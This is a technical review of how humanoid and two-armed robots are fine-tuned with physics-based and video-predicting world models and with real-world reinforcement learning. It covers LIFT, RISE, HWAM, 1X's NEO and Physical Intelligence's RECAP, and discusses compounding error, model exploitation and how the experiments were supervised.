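Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning*, adapted SSRL to humanoids in a method called LIFT. When they first trained a simulated Booster T1 from scratch, it failed to reach a target speed of just 0.2 metres per second within 48 hours of computing, so LIFT starts from a policy that can already walk.

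That policy is trained in large-scale simulation, much as in the standard recipe, but with soft actor-critic (SAC) instead of PPO. SAC is an off-policy algorithm that rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions. The world model then trains on all the saved simulation experience, so both networks are already competent when fine-tuning begins.

The world model is built around the equation of motion for a robot made of rigid parts:

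M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇) + G(q) = Bτ + JᵀF + τᵈ

The position q consists of the joint angles and the body's height and orientation. q̇ is the velocity of q, and q̈ is its acceleration. The terms fall into two groups.

| Term | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| M | Mass matrix: how strongly the body resists acceleration | Robot's design |
| C | Forces that arise from the motion itself, such as centrifugal force | Robot's design |
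| G | Gravity | Robot's design |
| Bτ | Motor torques, distributed to the joints | Calculated from the command |
| JᵀF | Contact forces, mainly from the floor, as they act on the joints | Neural network |
| τᵈ | Friction and other losses | Neural network |

The network outputs the last two terms as a single sum, τ_φ, along with an estimate of how uncertain the next state is. The model then solves for the acceleration,

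q̈ = M⁻¹(Bτ + τ_φ − C − G)

and adds it up over very short intervals to get the next speed and position.

When a 30-kilogram robot stands still, gravity pulls it down with about 294 newtons. The network has to supply an equal upward force, or the predicted robot would fall through the floor. When a foot pushes off, the network also has to supply a sideways force. It does not have to learn that an outstretched arm tips the body forward, because the mass matrix M and gravity term G already account for that. Learning the contact forces is still difficult, because they change abruptly at every step.

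SSRL's model left out the height of the body, which caused no problems with the four-legged Go1. When Huang and colleagues left it out for a humanoid, the imagined rollouts became unstable and fine-tuning failed.

### Why the random actions stay inside the model

For each joint, a SAC policy outputs a mean and a spread, such as a knee angle of 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 3. During fine-tuning, the physical robot always receives the mean, 20 degrees. Inside the world model, the algorithm draws random values around it, such as 17 or 24 degrees, to test whether a different angle would have earned more reward. Each imagined rollout starts from a state the real robot visited and lasts at most 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds. These rollouts supply most of the policy's training data, and only about 6% of the data comes from the real robot.

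Random commands are a poor way to explore with a heavy robot. If the noise in the commands is independent at every step, each joint's target jumps 50 times a second, which can unbalance a humanoid and damage its motors. With SSRL's policy, random noise made even the four-legged Go1 "unacceptably erratic".

*HumanoidNDM* (2026) reports that when a real Unitree G1 raised its arms sideways, ordinary random noise in its commands increased joint jitter about 17-fold and body rocking about 16-fold, compared with no noise.

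When the robot executes only the mean action, it repeats much the same movement, and the recorded data covers little else. *HumanoidNDM* adds variety by slowly shifting the motion that the policy is trying to follow, without altering the policy's commands. The robot then makes slightly different but smooth movements and keeps its balance as usual. On the real G1, this raised jitter by only about 30%. In simulation, the more varied data led to better fine-tuning than data collected without any perturbation. LIFT relies on its built-in physics to make up for unvaried data. That seems to have been enough for walking, but nobody has compared the two approaches on the same task.

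### What LIFT achieved in simulation

Huang and colleagues tested fine-tuning most thoroughly by moving the policy from one simulator to another. They pretrained it in MuJoCo Playground and fine-tuned it in Brax, which calculates contacts differently and stood in for the real world. The policy had practised speeds of up to 1 metre per second in pretraining, but its target speeds in Brax went up to 1.5.

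LIFT learned to walk steadily near the target speed in every task, averaged over eight training runs. It needed about 40,000 steps in Brax, which would be about 800 seconds on a robot. PPO, SAC without a world model, and the fast algorithm of Seo and colleagues all deteriorated or collapsed. These three methods normally depend on random actions in the data, but the test allowed only mean actions. The comparison therefore shows that they fail with such data, but doesn't show how they would perform with their usual exploration.

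When Huang and colleagues omitted the pretraining for both networks, the simulated T1 mostly learned to stand in place. When they omitted it only for the world model, the robot still learned to walk at the target speed, but learning took longer.

### What LIFT achieved on the real robot

For the hardware test, the researchers deliberately weakened the starting policy by removing most of the penalties that discourage wasteful movement. The resulting policy worked in both simulators but failed on the real T1. Fine-tuning on 80 to 590 seconds of real data improved the policy in all three training runs. The robot stood more upright, walked more smoothly, and held its forward speed better.

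This is good evidence that a few minutes of real data can repair a bad policy, but weaker evidence that LIFT improves on the usual practice, because a policy with the normal penalties had already walked on grass, mud and slopes without fine-tuning. The speed measurements are also uncertain, because the T1 estimated its speed by adding up accelerations, as in Bohlinger and Peters's method.

Collecting and using the 590 seconds of data took hours, because the robot moved for at most 8 seconds at a time and then waited while the computer updated the world model and the policy. The data required at least 74 of these rounds, and the team had to change batteries often. The T1 also has no sensor for its body height, so an external motion-capture system measured it, and the robot could practise only within view of the cameras.

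People supervised throughout. The software ended an attempt when a measurement such as tilt or speed passed a limit, and an operator stopped the robot remotely when it did something unsafe, such as drifting towards an obstacle. The motors then switched to a mode that damps movement. Afterwards, the robot's ordinary walking controller took it back to the start.

At least one of these limits, the need for motion capture, looks temporary. *HumanoidNDM* instead estimates the body's height from the joint angles and the direction of gravity, which works as long as the robot keeps a foot on the ground. It fine-tuned a real G1 for six motions, using 50 to 200 recorded attempts for each. When the robot swung an arm with a 1.5-kilogram weight on the hand, the original policy raised the arm to 0.98 metres and the fine-tuned one raised it to 1.40. In a one-legged balance with weights on the calves, the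 robot could not keep its foot in the air at all before fine-tuning, but afterwards held it up for 1.9 seconds on average. Each test had only three repetitions, and the method can handle only disturbances that stay the same over time.

### Compounding error

In an imagined rollout, each error in a prediction carries over into the next one. The leaning robot from the first section shows how fast this can go. With a time constant of 0.3 seconds, a lean grows by about 7% in each step of a fiftieth of a second. Suppose that the model misjudges the lean by just 0.01 degrees at every step, and that the model and the real robot receive the same commands. The error then follows

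eₖ₊₁ = 1.07eₖ + 0.01

The total prediction error reaches 0.41 degrees after 20 steps, which is tolerable. After 100 steps the formula gives 124 degrees, so the model may predict that the robot is standing when it has actually fallen. If the errors shrank by 5% a step instead of growing, the total would never exceed 0.2 degrees.

How developers train a world model affects which of these happens. The simplest way is to give the model a true recorded state, have it predict the next one, correct the prediction, and move on to another true state. A model trained this way never receives its own mistaken predictions as input during training. The alternative is to have it predict several steps in a row, each from its own previous output, and correct the whole sequence.

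Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, used simulated recordings of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, to compare a model trained on true states with one trained on its own predictions. The model trained on true states had 10% less error than the other when predicting one step ahead, but twice as much over 100 steps and five times as much over 368. By step 29, its predictions were worse than assuming the robot would stay as it was. Models trained on eight or more of their own steps tended to damp small errors, while those trained on one or two amplified them.

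LIFT's results fit this pattern. The robot sometimes failed to reach the target speed when its world model trained on single steps, but it learned reliably when the model trained on sequences of two or four steps.

### Model exploitation

Compounding error would be a problem even with a random policy, but RL makes it worse. The algorithm searches for actions with a high predicted return, which can be high because the action is good or because the model is wrong about it. Model exploitation occurs when a policy uses such errors to score well in prediction while performing badly in reality.

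Huang and colleagues saw how this can begin when they replaced LIFT's world model with an ensemble of five ordinary neural networks, keeping the simulated training data and all other settings the same. During imagined rollouts, the policy's random actions often went beyond anything in that data, and the ensemble predicted physically impossible states, including impossible heights for the robot's body. These predictions made the critic's errors explode, and the policy's return stayed near zero. This was a breakdown in training rather than exploitation of the model's errors, since the policy never performed well. LIFT's equation of motion prevented the breakdown by ruling out many absurd movements.

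In Singh's audit, policies trained in three rebuilt world models had imagined returns between 3.8 and 5.1, compared with 2.1 for a policy trained in the original model. At most 0.2% of their imagined attempts ended in a fall, but in a physics simulator the same policies fell in all 80 attempts. The recordings contained only 200 seconds of flawless walking, so the models had no examples of falls to learn from. The policies had moved far outside the recorded states, where the models did not predict that they were about to fall.

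Better prediction does not necessarily solve this. Singh also fine-tuned the original model on data from the physics simulator and tested 18 versions. All of them predicted one and eight steps ahead more accurately than the original, yet 13 no longer produced policies that walked. A more promising check was to take a policy already known to walk and test whether it also walked inside the model. These results come from one four-legged robot, on flat ground and entirely in simulation, so they point to a possible problem for humanoids but do not show that humanoids have it.

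### Physics, short rollouts and better data

Building in physics, as SSRL and LIFT do, helps most when real data are scarce. In a simulated test with a softer and more slippery floor, SSRL's model predicted 20 steps ahead much more accurately than purely neural ones. The benefit depends on the known terms being right. If the robot picks up a full bucket, M and G no longer describe it, and the network has to correct for the error. *HumanoidNDM* and *SuperMimic* do without built-in physics and use neural networks to predict the motion. *HumanoidNDM*'s network predicts from a history of recent readings, and its training also penalises errors in the positions of the robot's limbs.

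Another precaution is to keep imagined rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) introduced rollouts that branch from states the real system has visited and continue for only a few steps, so errors have little time to grow. LIFT follows this scheme, starting with rollouts of one step and lengthening them to 20 as the model improves. It also ends a rollout if the predicted height, tilt or speed passes a limit.

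Rollouts can be too short, though. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows mathematically that a policy trained on extremely short rollouts does not account for the future. A humanoid's stride lasts longer than 0.4 seconds, so LIFT depends on the critic to estimate how good the state at the end of a rollout is for continuing, and short rollouts do not help if that estimate is wrong.

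Developers can also penalise the policy for going where the model is unsure. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained five prediction networks that share a common base and measured how much they disagreed. They subtracted this disagreement, u, from the reward:

r̃ = r − λu

The factor λ sets the strength of the penalty. The invented numbers below show its effect when a robot can run, walk or stand.

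| Behaviour | Reward r | Disagreement u | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 1.00 | 0.70 | **0.65** | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| Walking | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.55 | **0.50** | 0.40 |
| Standing | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 | **0.45** |

Li and colleagues found much the same with ANYmal D. A λ of 1 worked. At 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in imagination but then collided with things or failed to walk, and at 2 or above, the robot stood still or barely moved. The method also produced a policy that walked on the real ANYmal D after training on about an hour of recorded data, without a physics simulator. The data came from a policy that could already walk competently, so the robot did not have to fall to learn. The researchers tested the method on the G1 humanoid only in simulation.

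In Singh's audit of the released version of this model, predictions with more disagreement tended to be worse, with a rank correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps. But the disagreement was far too small for the size of the error. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the 68% expected if disagreement measured the error accurately. The gap also widened along the rollout, so no single value of λ can correct it. In another of Singh's experiments, with a newly trained model, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end each imagined attempt after a single step to avoid further penalties.

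Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) warn in *Simulation Distillation* that a planning algorithm will "exploit model errors wherever coverage is weak". The most direct remedy is to give the model examples of failure, so they trained a world model in simulation on deliberate mistakes, failed attempts and recoveries. This meant the real robot didn't have to supply the falls. On the real robot, they updated only the part of the model that predicts the effects of actions and left the part that judges outcomes unchanged. A four-legged robot and a robot arm both improved with 15 to 30 minutes of real data.

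### Is imagined exploration safer?

Nguyen and colleagues rank methods of improving a robot after deployment by physical risk, and the risk falls as the methods rely more on learned models. This is surely correct for deliberate exploration. LIFT never randomly alters the commands sent to the robot, and the measurements on the G1 show how much shaking this avoids.

Even without random noise in its actions, a robot can fall because its policy exploits errors in the world model. After every update, the robot carries out mean actions untested on hardware. SSRL's Go1 executed only mean actions and still fell often during the first minute and a half. Because the same state always leads to the same command, the robot is likely to repeat a mistake until the next update. LIFT's limits on tilt and speed end an attempt that is already going wrong. Its world model could in principle check a command before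 the robot moves, as some safety filters do, but LIFT uses it only for training.

Caution on the robot may also leave the model least accurate about near-falls, where accuracy matters most, because careful walking produces little real data to correct those predictions. Smooth variation, as used in *HumanoidNDM*, is a reasonable compromise, although it requires deliberately making the robot move in slightly unfamiliar ways.

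It is hard to say how much safer the whole procedure is, because Huang and colleagues report returns and tracking errors but not how often the T1 fell or an operator stopped it. Much of the protection probably comes from starting with a policy that can nearly walk, which would help any fine-tuning method. A proper test would fine-tune the same starting policy on the same robot with and without random actions, and count the falls.

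LIFT's model also covers only the robot's own body. Its state contains joint angles, speeds, orientation and height, but no chairs, walls or people, so a policy that performs perfectly in the model can still make the real robot walk into someone. Predicting that collision requires a model of the surroundings, which is one reason researchers are training world models on video.

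## What can video-predicting world models teach a humanoid?

A world model trained on video predicts future camera images, so it can cover the surroundings that LIFT's model leaves out. Nobody has to label the training data, because the later frames of any video already show what happened next.

Most of these models generate video by removing noise. In flow matching, a common version of the method, the training algorithm mixes a real clip X with random noise ε:

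X_τ = (1 − τ)X + τε

Here τ runs from 0 (the real clip) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the mixture, the current camera image and usually an instruction such as "pick up the cup", and learns to predict the difference ε − X. For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and the noise is −0.4, the half-and-half mixture is 0.2 and the correct difference is −1.2. Subtracting half of that difference from 0.2 gives back 0.8. To make a new clip, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in several steps, guided by the image and any instruction.

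### How a prediction becomes a movement

A predicted video may show a hand closing around a cup, but it contains no motor commands. A second network, called an inverse dynamics model, can supply them by comparing two frames and estimating which commands took the robot from one to the other. It has to learn from recordings of the robot itself, since only these pair images with commands, but the robot doesn't need to be performing a task in them.

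A single network can also generate the images and the commands together. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, did this with DreamZero, a model from NVIDIA with 14 billion parameters. In simplified form, joint prediction combines the same two jobs:

p(video, actions | past, instruction) = p(video | past, instruction) × p(actions | past, video)

Training one network to predict both images and commands is meant to keep the two consistent. DreamZero produces new commands about seven times a second. After each short stretch of movement, real camera images replace the predicted ones, so prediction errors in the video don't carry over into the next stretch.

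A robot can also consider several possible commands, predict a video for each and carry out the one that looks best. In *WB-RSI*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used this method on a Unitree G1, scoring the predicted videos on measures such as how high an object rises. Their full system, which also stores past successes and failures, completed 90% of attempts at five physical tasks. They measured how much the video model helped only in simulation, where the robot moved a box in all 30 tests with the model and in 27 without it.

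This last method requires a model that takes commands as input. A model that takes only an instruction can show how the robot might look doing a job, but not what a particular command would cause. Companies and researchers call both kinds world models, although only the kind that takes commands can serve as a simulator for RL.

### 1X's world model for NEO

1X (2026), the maker of a household humanoid called NEO, described in January how it controls the robot with an instruction-driven video model:

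1. The company started with a video generator of 14 billion parameters that had already learned from web video.
2. It trained this model on 900 hours of first-person human video. The model could then generate scenes of people handling objects, but still had trouble showing NEO doing so.
3. It continued training on 70 hours of recordings from NEO, over 98% of which showed the robot picking things up or putting them down.
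4. It trained an inverse dynamics model on 400 hours of robot data, including random movements. This network compares images eight frames apart and builds on a model that estimates depth.
5. In use, the system takes one starting image and an instruction, generates a five-second video, extracts the movements and sends them to NEO.

The system therefore needed more robot data than the 70 hours, but 1X still did not have to demonstrate each new task by remote control.

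Generating the five-second clip takes 11 seconds, and extracting the movements takes another second. If NEO then moves at the speed shown in the video, its last movement depends on an image 17 seconds old. It does not replan along the way, even if someone moves the object or reaches into the space. 1X lists faster generation and replanning as future work.

1X tested eight tasks 30 times each. NEO never managed to draw a smiley face or pour cereal, although 30 failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 10%. It had some success at the other six: grabbing chips, opening a sliding door, steaming a shirt, ironing a shirt, using a watering can and scrubbing a dish. Of these, only grabbing chips resembled the robot training data. When 1X left out the human video, NEO never succeeded in scrubbing the dish. The comparison was not blind, but it suggests that the human video contributed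 something the robot data lacked.

In a separate test, NEO tried to pull a tissue from a box. It succeeded 30% of the time with one generated video, and 45% when the system generated eight and used the best. If each video independently had a 30% chance of working, at least one of the eight would work 94% of the time. The videos aren't independent, because they all start from the same image, but the small improvement suggests that a video often looks good without showing why the attempt will fail. According to 1X, one reason for failure is that the model learned from single-camera video and estimates depth poorly, so the real hand can stop short of an object or overshoot it even though the hand in the video reaches it.

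The launch publicity made stronger claims. The Robot Report quotes a 1X researcher who said that users can "turn any prompt into a fully autonomous robot action". Its list of demonstrations includes operating a toilet seat and brushing a person's hair. These show that NEO completed the movements at least once, but neither task was among the eight that 1X tested repeatedly.

### RISE: practice inside a video model

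1X's robot follows an imagined video directly. *RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the video model as a practice environment, which the robot no longer needs after training. A dynamics model uses recent camera images and a sequence of commands to predict the images that would follow. A value model then estimates how far the task has progressed in each predicted image.

The researchers trained the value model in two ways. First, it learned to estimate how much of a recorded attempt had passed, so an image halfway through should score about 0.5. This method gives a score at every moment, but the score hardly changes after a small slip. The model therefore also learned from successful and failed attempts, with a final reward of +1 or −1 that influences the scores of earlier images.

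For a sequence of H commands, the advantage is the average predicted value minus the current one:

A = (1/H) · [V(ô₁) + V(ô₂) + … + V(ô_H)] − V(o₀)

The current image is o₀, and ô₁ to ô_H are the predicted images. In an invented example, the robot is reaching for a brick and the current value is 0.40. If the predicted values are 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, the advantage is about +0.13. If the brick slips and the predicted values are 0.45, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10, the advantage is about −0.09.

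The policy is a VLA that takes an advantage as an extra input. During practice, the algorithm picks a real recorded situation and runs the policy with this input set to its highest value. The two models calculate the advantage the resulting commands would actually have, and the policy learns to associate the commands with that advantage. Bad commands are useful too, because the policy learns to produce them only when the input is low. On the real robot, the system always sets the input to its highest value. Each imagined rollout covers at most two command sequences, to limit compounding error. Rollouts can be this short because the value model makes it unnecessary to simulate the task to the end.

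Yang and colleagues tested RISE on a two-armed AgileX robot, not a humanoid. The tasks were sorting bricks from a moving conveyor belt, packing clothes into a backpack and zipping it, and closing a box with a cup inside. All the methods compared started from π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. DSRL leaves the VLA's weights unchanged and uses RL to choose the random noise from which the VLA generates commands. RECAP uses advantages, as RISE does, but learns only from recorded data.

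| Method | Brick sorting | Backpack packing | Box closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, trained on demonstrations | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| π0.5 with human corrections (DAgger) | 15% | 50% | 40% |
| π0.5 with PPO | 10% | 35% | 10% |
| π0.5 with DSRL | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| RECAP | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| RISE | 85% | 85% | 95% |

RECAP is the most informative comparison because it used the same recorded data. The gap of 35 to 45 points between the two methods is good evidence that imagined practice helped. In another test, on brick sorting, the success rate was 35% without imagined practice, 40% when the policy learned from its own scored commands, and 70% when it also continued from the imagined images. The full system had reached 85% on the same task in the main comparison, rather than 70%, so gaps of 10 or 15 points are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

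RISE still depended on real experience, including failed attempts and human corrections. Brick sorting succeeded 5% of the time when recorded data made up 10% of each training batch, and 50% of the time when it made up 60%. The dynamics model needed about seven days of general training on 16 high-end graphics chips, then another three days on eight chips for the specific tasks. It can predict physically impossible events in rare situations, and a policy trained on those predictions could learn to exploit the errors.

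### A full-size humanoid

A humanoid's balance controller alters the commands that the policy sends. *HWAM* (Yang, Rong and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the joints of the LimX OLI, a full-size humanoid, were from their commanded angles. The average was 4.4 degrees, compared with 0.6 degrees for a stationary two-armed robot. At the shoulder of a straight 60-centimetre arm, an error of 4.4 degrees would put the hand nearly 5 centimetres off. A model that links commands directly to future images has to learn how the joints deviate from the commands as well as how the movement affects the scene.

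The HWAM model therefore predicts each command together with the body position that results from it. Training alternates between predicting video from commands and body positions, inferring commands and positions from video, and generating them from the current images alone. The robot uses only the last method, so it doesn't have to wait for the model to predict video.

The physical trials covered placing a chosen sweet in the right part of a tray, collecting four objects in a basket, and handling a plush toy while moving the whole body. The competing models included Fast-WAM, which also learns from video prediction but outputs only commands, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5.

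| Model | Sweets | Four objects | Plush toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HWAM | 70.6% | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| π0.5 | 62.5% | 45.0% | 60.7% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 40.5% | 42.5% | 60.0% |
| Fast-WAM | 43.3% | 0% | 60.0% |

HWAM placed the sweet correctly in 84 of 119 trials (95% confidence interval 62% to 78%). That is clearly better than Fast-WAM (35% to 52%), but the interval overlaps with π0.5's (54% to 71%). Still, HWAM matched π0.5 without the earlier training on other robots' data that π0.5 had.

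HWAM's predicted videos were no better than those of the variants it outperformed. By contrast, both 1X and Ye and colleagues found that better videos went with better actions. The results may differ because a robot following a predicted video copies the video's mistakes, while HWAM uses video only to help train the policy. The policy also learned from 404 to 4,220 robot demonstrations per task, so these trials don't show whether human video can replace robot data.

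### The case for human video

In *World Models and the Data Problem in Robotics*, Jang (2026) argues that robots can learn largely from video of people. Jang, who helped lead the DreamZero project, considers data a greater obstacle than hardware or algorithms. Recordings of remotely controlled robots are limited by the number of robots and by the situations researchers think to stage, whereas eight billion people handle objects all day. Jang imagines a model trained on 100 million hours of first-person video, about 150 human lifetimes. It could learn how actions change the world without any record of motor commands, and would then need a relatively small amount of robot data to use this knowledge to control a robot.

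He thinks a humanoid body would make this connection easier. To lift a credit card off a table, a person slides a fingertip under the edge, and a robot with fingers can copy that. A robot with a two-jaw gripper has to push the card to the edge of the table and clamp it from the side, which human video rarely shows.

In *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination* (John, 2026), the Harvard researcher Yilun Du makes the related argument that video contains information about physical behaviour that language lacks. Du acknowledges that his team ran many of its tests in fairly static surroundings.

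The best evidence for this side comes from *Open-HumanWAM* by Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), who trained models on 100 to 50,000 hours of first-person human video, adapted them to a robot and tested them in simulation. Success in unfamiliar conditions rose roughly with the logarithm of the hours, so each tenfold increase produced a similar gain. The gain was larger when the added video also covered more tasks and places. In tests on physical robots with changes of tablecloth and lighting, a policy trained with human video succeeded 67.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for one trained without it.

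Another of their experiments comes closer to Jang's claim. Adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised the average success rate on 20 physical tasks from 20.0% to 30.5%, without training on those tasks. The improvement is useful, but it took four times as much data, and the robots still failed more than two-thirds of the time. Ma and colleagues also limited the commands to two arms because the head and body movements in the videos were too irregular to teach walking.

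Smaller amounts of video can help if they closely match the task. DreamZero's performance on unfamiliar tasks improved by more than 42% in relative terms after training on 12 minutes of human video without motor commands. But Jang says such abilities are in an "AI Slop" phase, in which the robot makes roughly the right movement, but not accurately or reliably.

### What the images leave out

Two doors can swing open in the same way even though one needs a much harder pull. In *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026) tested whether 13 image, video and robot models register such differences. They froze each model and used videos with synchronised force measurements to train a very simple readout that estimated force from the model's internal signals. Most models' signals indicated when contact occurred, but not how strong it was. The best model explained at most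 17% of the variation in force, and on one of the two datasets most did worse than always guessing the average. Larger models were no better, and further training on robot data did not reliably help. These results are a warning about the models, but they don't measure how hard a robot would push, because a simple readout may miss information that a full policy could use.

Generated videos also contain physical mistakes that are easy to overlook. *WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 video generators on 300 robot tasks and scored their videos with a model trained on human ratings. All 13 scored lowest on whether contact caused the right response and whether objects had proper support. In typical errors, an object rises while the gripper closes on empty space, or follows the hand after the robot has let go. Even the three best generators made errors of each kind in about one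 video in six or seven. Twelve of the 13 did better with robot hands than with grippers, which fits Jang's preference for human-like bodies, though the test did not establish the cause.

Such a mistake matters more when a robot acts on the video. *RoboWM-Bench* (2026) converted generated videos into robot movements and found additional problems with precise contact, soft objects and long tasks.

The evidence on unusual actions is more mixed. In the RISE experiments, two existing video models often showed movements that did not match the commands, even after training on the same tasks. Training on many different actions in the same scene roughly halved this error in RISE's own model. *GreenWAM* (2026) reports that when researchers scaled the commanded movement from zero to one and a half times its recorded size, the movement in the generated video grew with it. This held for all six kinds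 of robot tested, including humanoids, but each was tested on only one recording. Enlarging an ordinary reach is also a milder test than a stumble or a collision, which the model would need to predict for a humanoid practising in imagination.

Human video can therefore reduce the amount of robot data that a humanoid needs, especially for unfamiliar objects and surroundings, but no system described here worked without robot data. Force is the most serious omission from video for a robot near people, because a video of NEO brushing someone's hair would look much the same whether the brush pressed lightly or painfully hard. Jang hopes that models trained on a broad range of video will need only a little data on touch and force. Some evidence supports this. When Tristram and colleagues trained a video model directly on force measurements from robots, its estimates improved, and the improvement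 carried over to the other dataset. But collecting those measurements required robots with force sensors to do physical tasks.

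## How much do robots improve by practising real tasks?

A robot that practises a real task learns from the actual forces, friction and delays, so it needs no simulator or world model to predict them. But practice on hardware is slow, so developers usually start with a policy that has already learned the task from demonstrations. Three projects published between November 2025 and October 2026 give the best evidence of how much practice improves such a policy. All three used two-armed robots to handle objects, and none tested walking.

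### Why imitation has a ceiling

A policy that copies demonstrations moves at the demonstrator's speed. Playing its commands back faster works at first, but beyond a certain speed the arm starts to pull away before the gripper has closed.

Robots also learn little about failure from demonstrations. Behaviour cloning scores a command by its distance from the recorded one, so training penalises an error that drops a cup no more than a harmless error of the same size. Lei (2025), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a policy trained without failures doesn't learn to avoid the situations that lead to them.

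*KinetIQ Ascend*, Humanoid's June 2026 report on practising with real robots, points out that a human demonstrator has information that the policy lacks. For example, an operator may reach for the lid because they remember packing the charger. A policy without that memory may learn to reach for the lid whenever the table looks a certain way, and fail when it looks different.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), by a team from Tsinghua University, the robot maker AgiBot and the company Infinigence AI, reports success rates for human operators and learned policies on five tasks. Six people who controlled the robots remotely succeeded in 80.7% of attempts on average, while a policy trained only on demonstrations averaged 36.3%. When people also took over during the policy's attempts and the team trained on their corrections, the policy's average rose to 81.0%. On flower arranging, the corrected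 policy succeeded in 98.3% of attempts, compared with 90.8% for the human operators. One likely reason is that the team used corrections only from attempts that ended in success, while the human average includes people's failures. Human performance therefore limits a policy's reliability less strictly than its speed.

### RECAP: labelling actions as better or worse than expected

The company Physical Intelligence used a method called RECAP to improve a VLA called π\*0.6. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, tested RECAP on a stationary, non-humanoid rig with two six-jointed arms, two-fingered grippers and three cameras. In the original version of RECAP, the robot makes new attempts between rounds of training. The RISE experiments used RECAP as a comparison method, but in that version it learned only from recorded data.

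Each round begins with the robot attempting the task. A person labels every attempt as a success or failure, and an operator may take over to correct a mistake. The reward is −1 for every time step, 0 at the moment of success, and a large negative number for a failed attempt. A value function, V, learns to predict the total reward still to come from the camera images and the instruction. For an attempt that is going well, this is simply minus the number of steps left. The advantage of an action compares the prediction before it with what happened over the next N steps:

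A = (r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{N−1}) + V(o_N) − V(o₀)

In an invented example, the robot is folding a shirt and V predicts 3,000 more steps, or one minute at 50 steps a second. If V predicts 2,900 more after 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = +50, because the robot is one second ahead of the prediction. If the shirt slips instead and the prediction rises to 3,400 steps, the advantage is −50 − 3,400 + 3,000 = −450.

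RECAP then turns each advantage into a text label. Actions whose advantage is above a threshold get "Advantage: positive" and the rest get "Advantage: negative", except that human corrections always count as positive. The label works much like the advantage input in RISE. The policy learns from both good and bad actions, and always receives the positive label when the robot is performing a task.

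A small example shows why this improves the policy. Say the policy uses a firm grasp 30% of the time and a loose one 70% of the time, and that 80% of firm grasps but only 20% of loose ones earn the positive label. Positive firm grasps then make up 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of all grasps, and positive loose grasps make up 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. Given the positive label, the policy will choose the firm grasp 24/(24 + 14) = 63% of the time, up from 30%. The method's main limit is that it can only label actions that the policy tries or a person demonstrates. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on the policy's randomness and on human corrections to find new solutions.

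RECAP uses labels instead of PPO because PPO needs the probability of each action, which is hard to calculate for a policy that generates commands by flow matching. In a comparison on the same data for folding T-shirts and shorts, a version of PPO was stable only with a very tight limit on each update, and it completed far fewer folds per hour than RECAP.

#### What RECAP achieved

π\*0.6 had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, and then on demonstrations of each test task. The gains below come from practice after that.

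| Task | Time limit | Result of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 50% more completed per hour after two rounds |
| Folding varied laundry (tested on button-up shirts) | 500 s | More than twice as many per hour, about half as many failures |
| Making a double espresso | 200 s | More than twice as many per hour, about half as many failures |
| Folding, labelling and stacking a box | 600 s | Twice as many per hour after two rounds |

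The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. The company also had the robot make espresso for 13 hours and fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours.

Box assembly slowed down after the first round of practice and improved only after the second, although each round included 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human corrections. T-shirt folding needed less practice, with 300 attempts on four robots in each round and no human corrections.

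The clearest evidence that robots can learn from their own failures comes from a narrower test. Amin and colleagues laid a T-shirt on the table in a position that often led the starting policy to fold it incorrectly, with the collar facing down. After training on two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the policy folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

RECAP depends on its value function, which can be wrong. In *WCM*, Fei, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that value functions usually rely on a single image, which may not show whether an object is moving or how contact is developing. They trained a value function on a short history of images and also trained it to predict what would come next. On seven tasks with a single WidowX arm, this worked better than a standard value function, including in a version of RECAP. Physical Intelligence also has a newer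 model, presented in *π0.7* (2026).

### KinetIQ Ascend: practice at increasing speed

The company Humanoid applied PPO directly to its own VLA. It calls the robot its "bimanual Alpha system". The Robot Report lists both a wheeled Alpha for industry and a two-legged one for research and household use. The tests probably used the wheeled version, since Humanoid's product page for the *HMND 01 Alpha Wheeled* advertises Ascend as part of that robot. The wheeled version is 2.2 metres tall and weighs 300 kilograms.

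Humanoid's VLA also uses flow matching, so the company's engineers had to solve the probability problem that RECAP avoids. During practice, the software adds random noise at one of the policy's noise-removal steps, which makes the probability of the resulting command easy to calculate. The noise also makes the robot explore. The engineers set it to the highest level that didn't noticeably harm performance and kept the last step free of added noise, to limit jerky movement.

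A second difficulty came from acting and learning on different computers. Given the same weights, the robot's onboard chip and the training server calculate slightly different probabilities for the same command. PPO's updates depend on a ratio of probabilities, so a small mismatch can distort them. Having the server recalculate the original probability made learning faster and more stable.

The reward is sparse. The robot receives a reward for completing the task and a penalty for mistakes that software can easily detect, such as closing the gripper on nothing. There is no separate reward for speed because discounting already makes faster success worth more. An attempt ends without the success reward if the force at the wrist exceeds a limit.

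#### The speed curriculum

Random noise produces only small variations on what the policy already does, so it is unlikely to lead to a much faster way of working. Humanoid therefore speeds up the robot directly, using software that plays back the policy's sequence of target positions faster than the demonstrations. The policy performs worse at first, then learns the timing that the higher speed requires.

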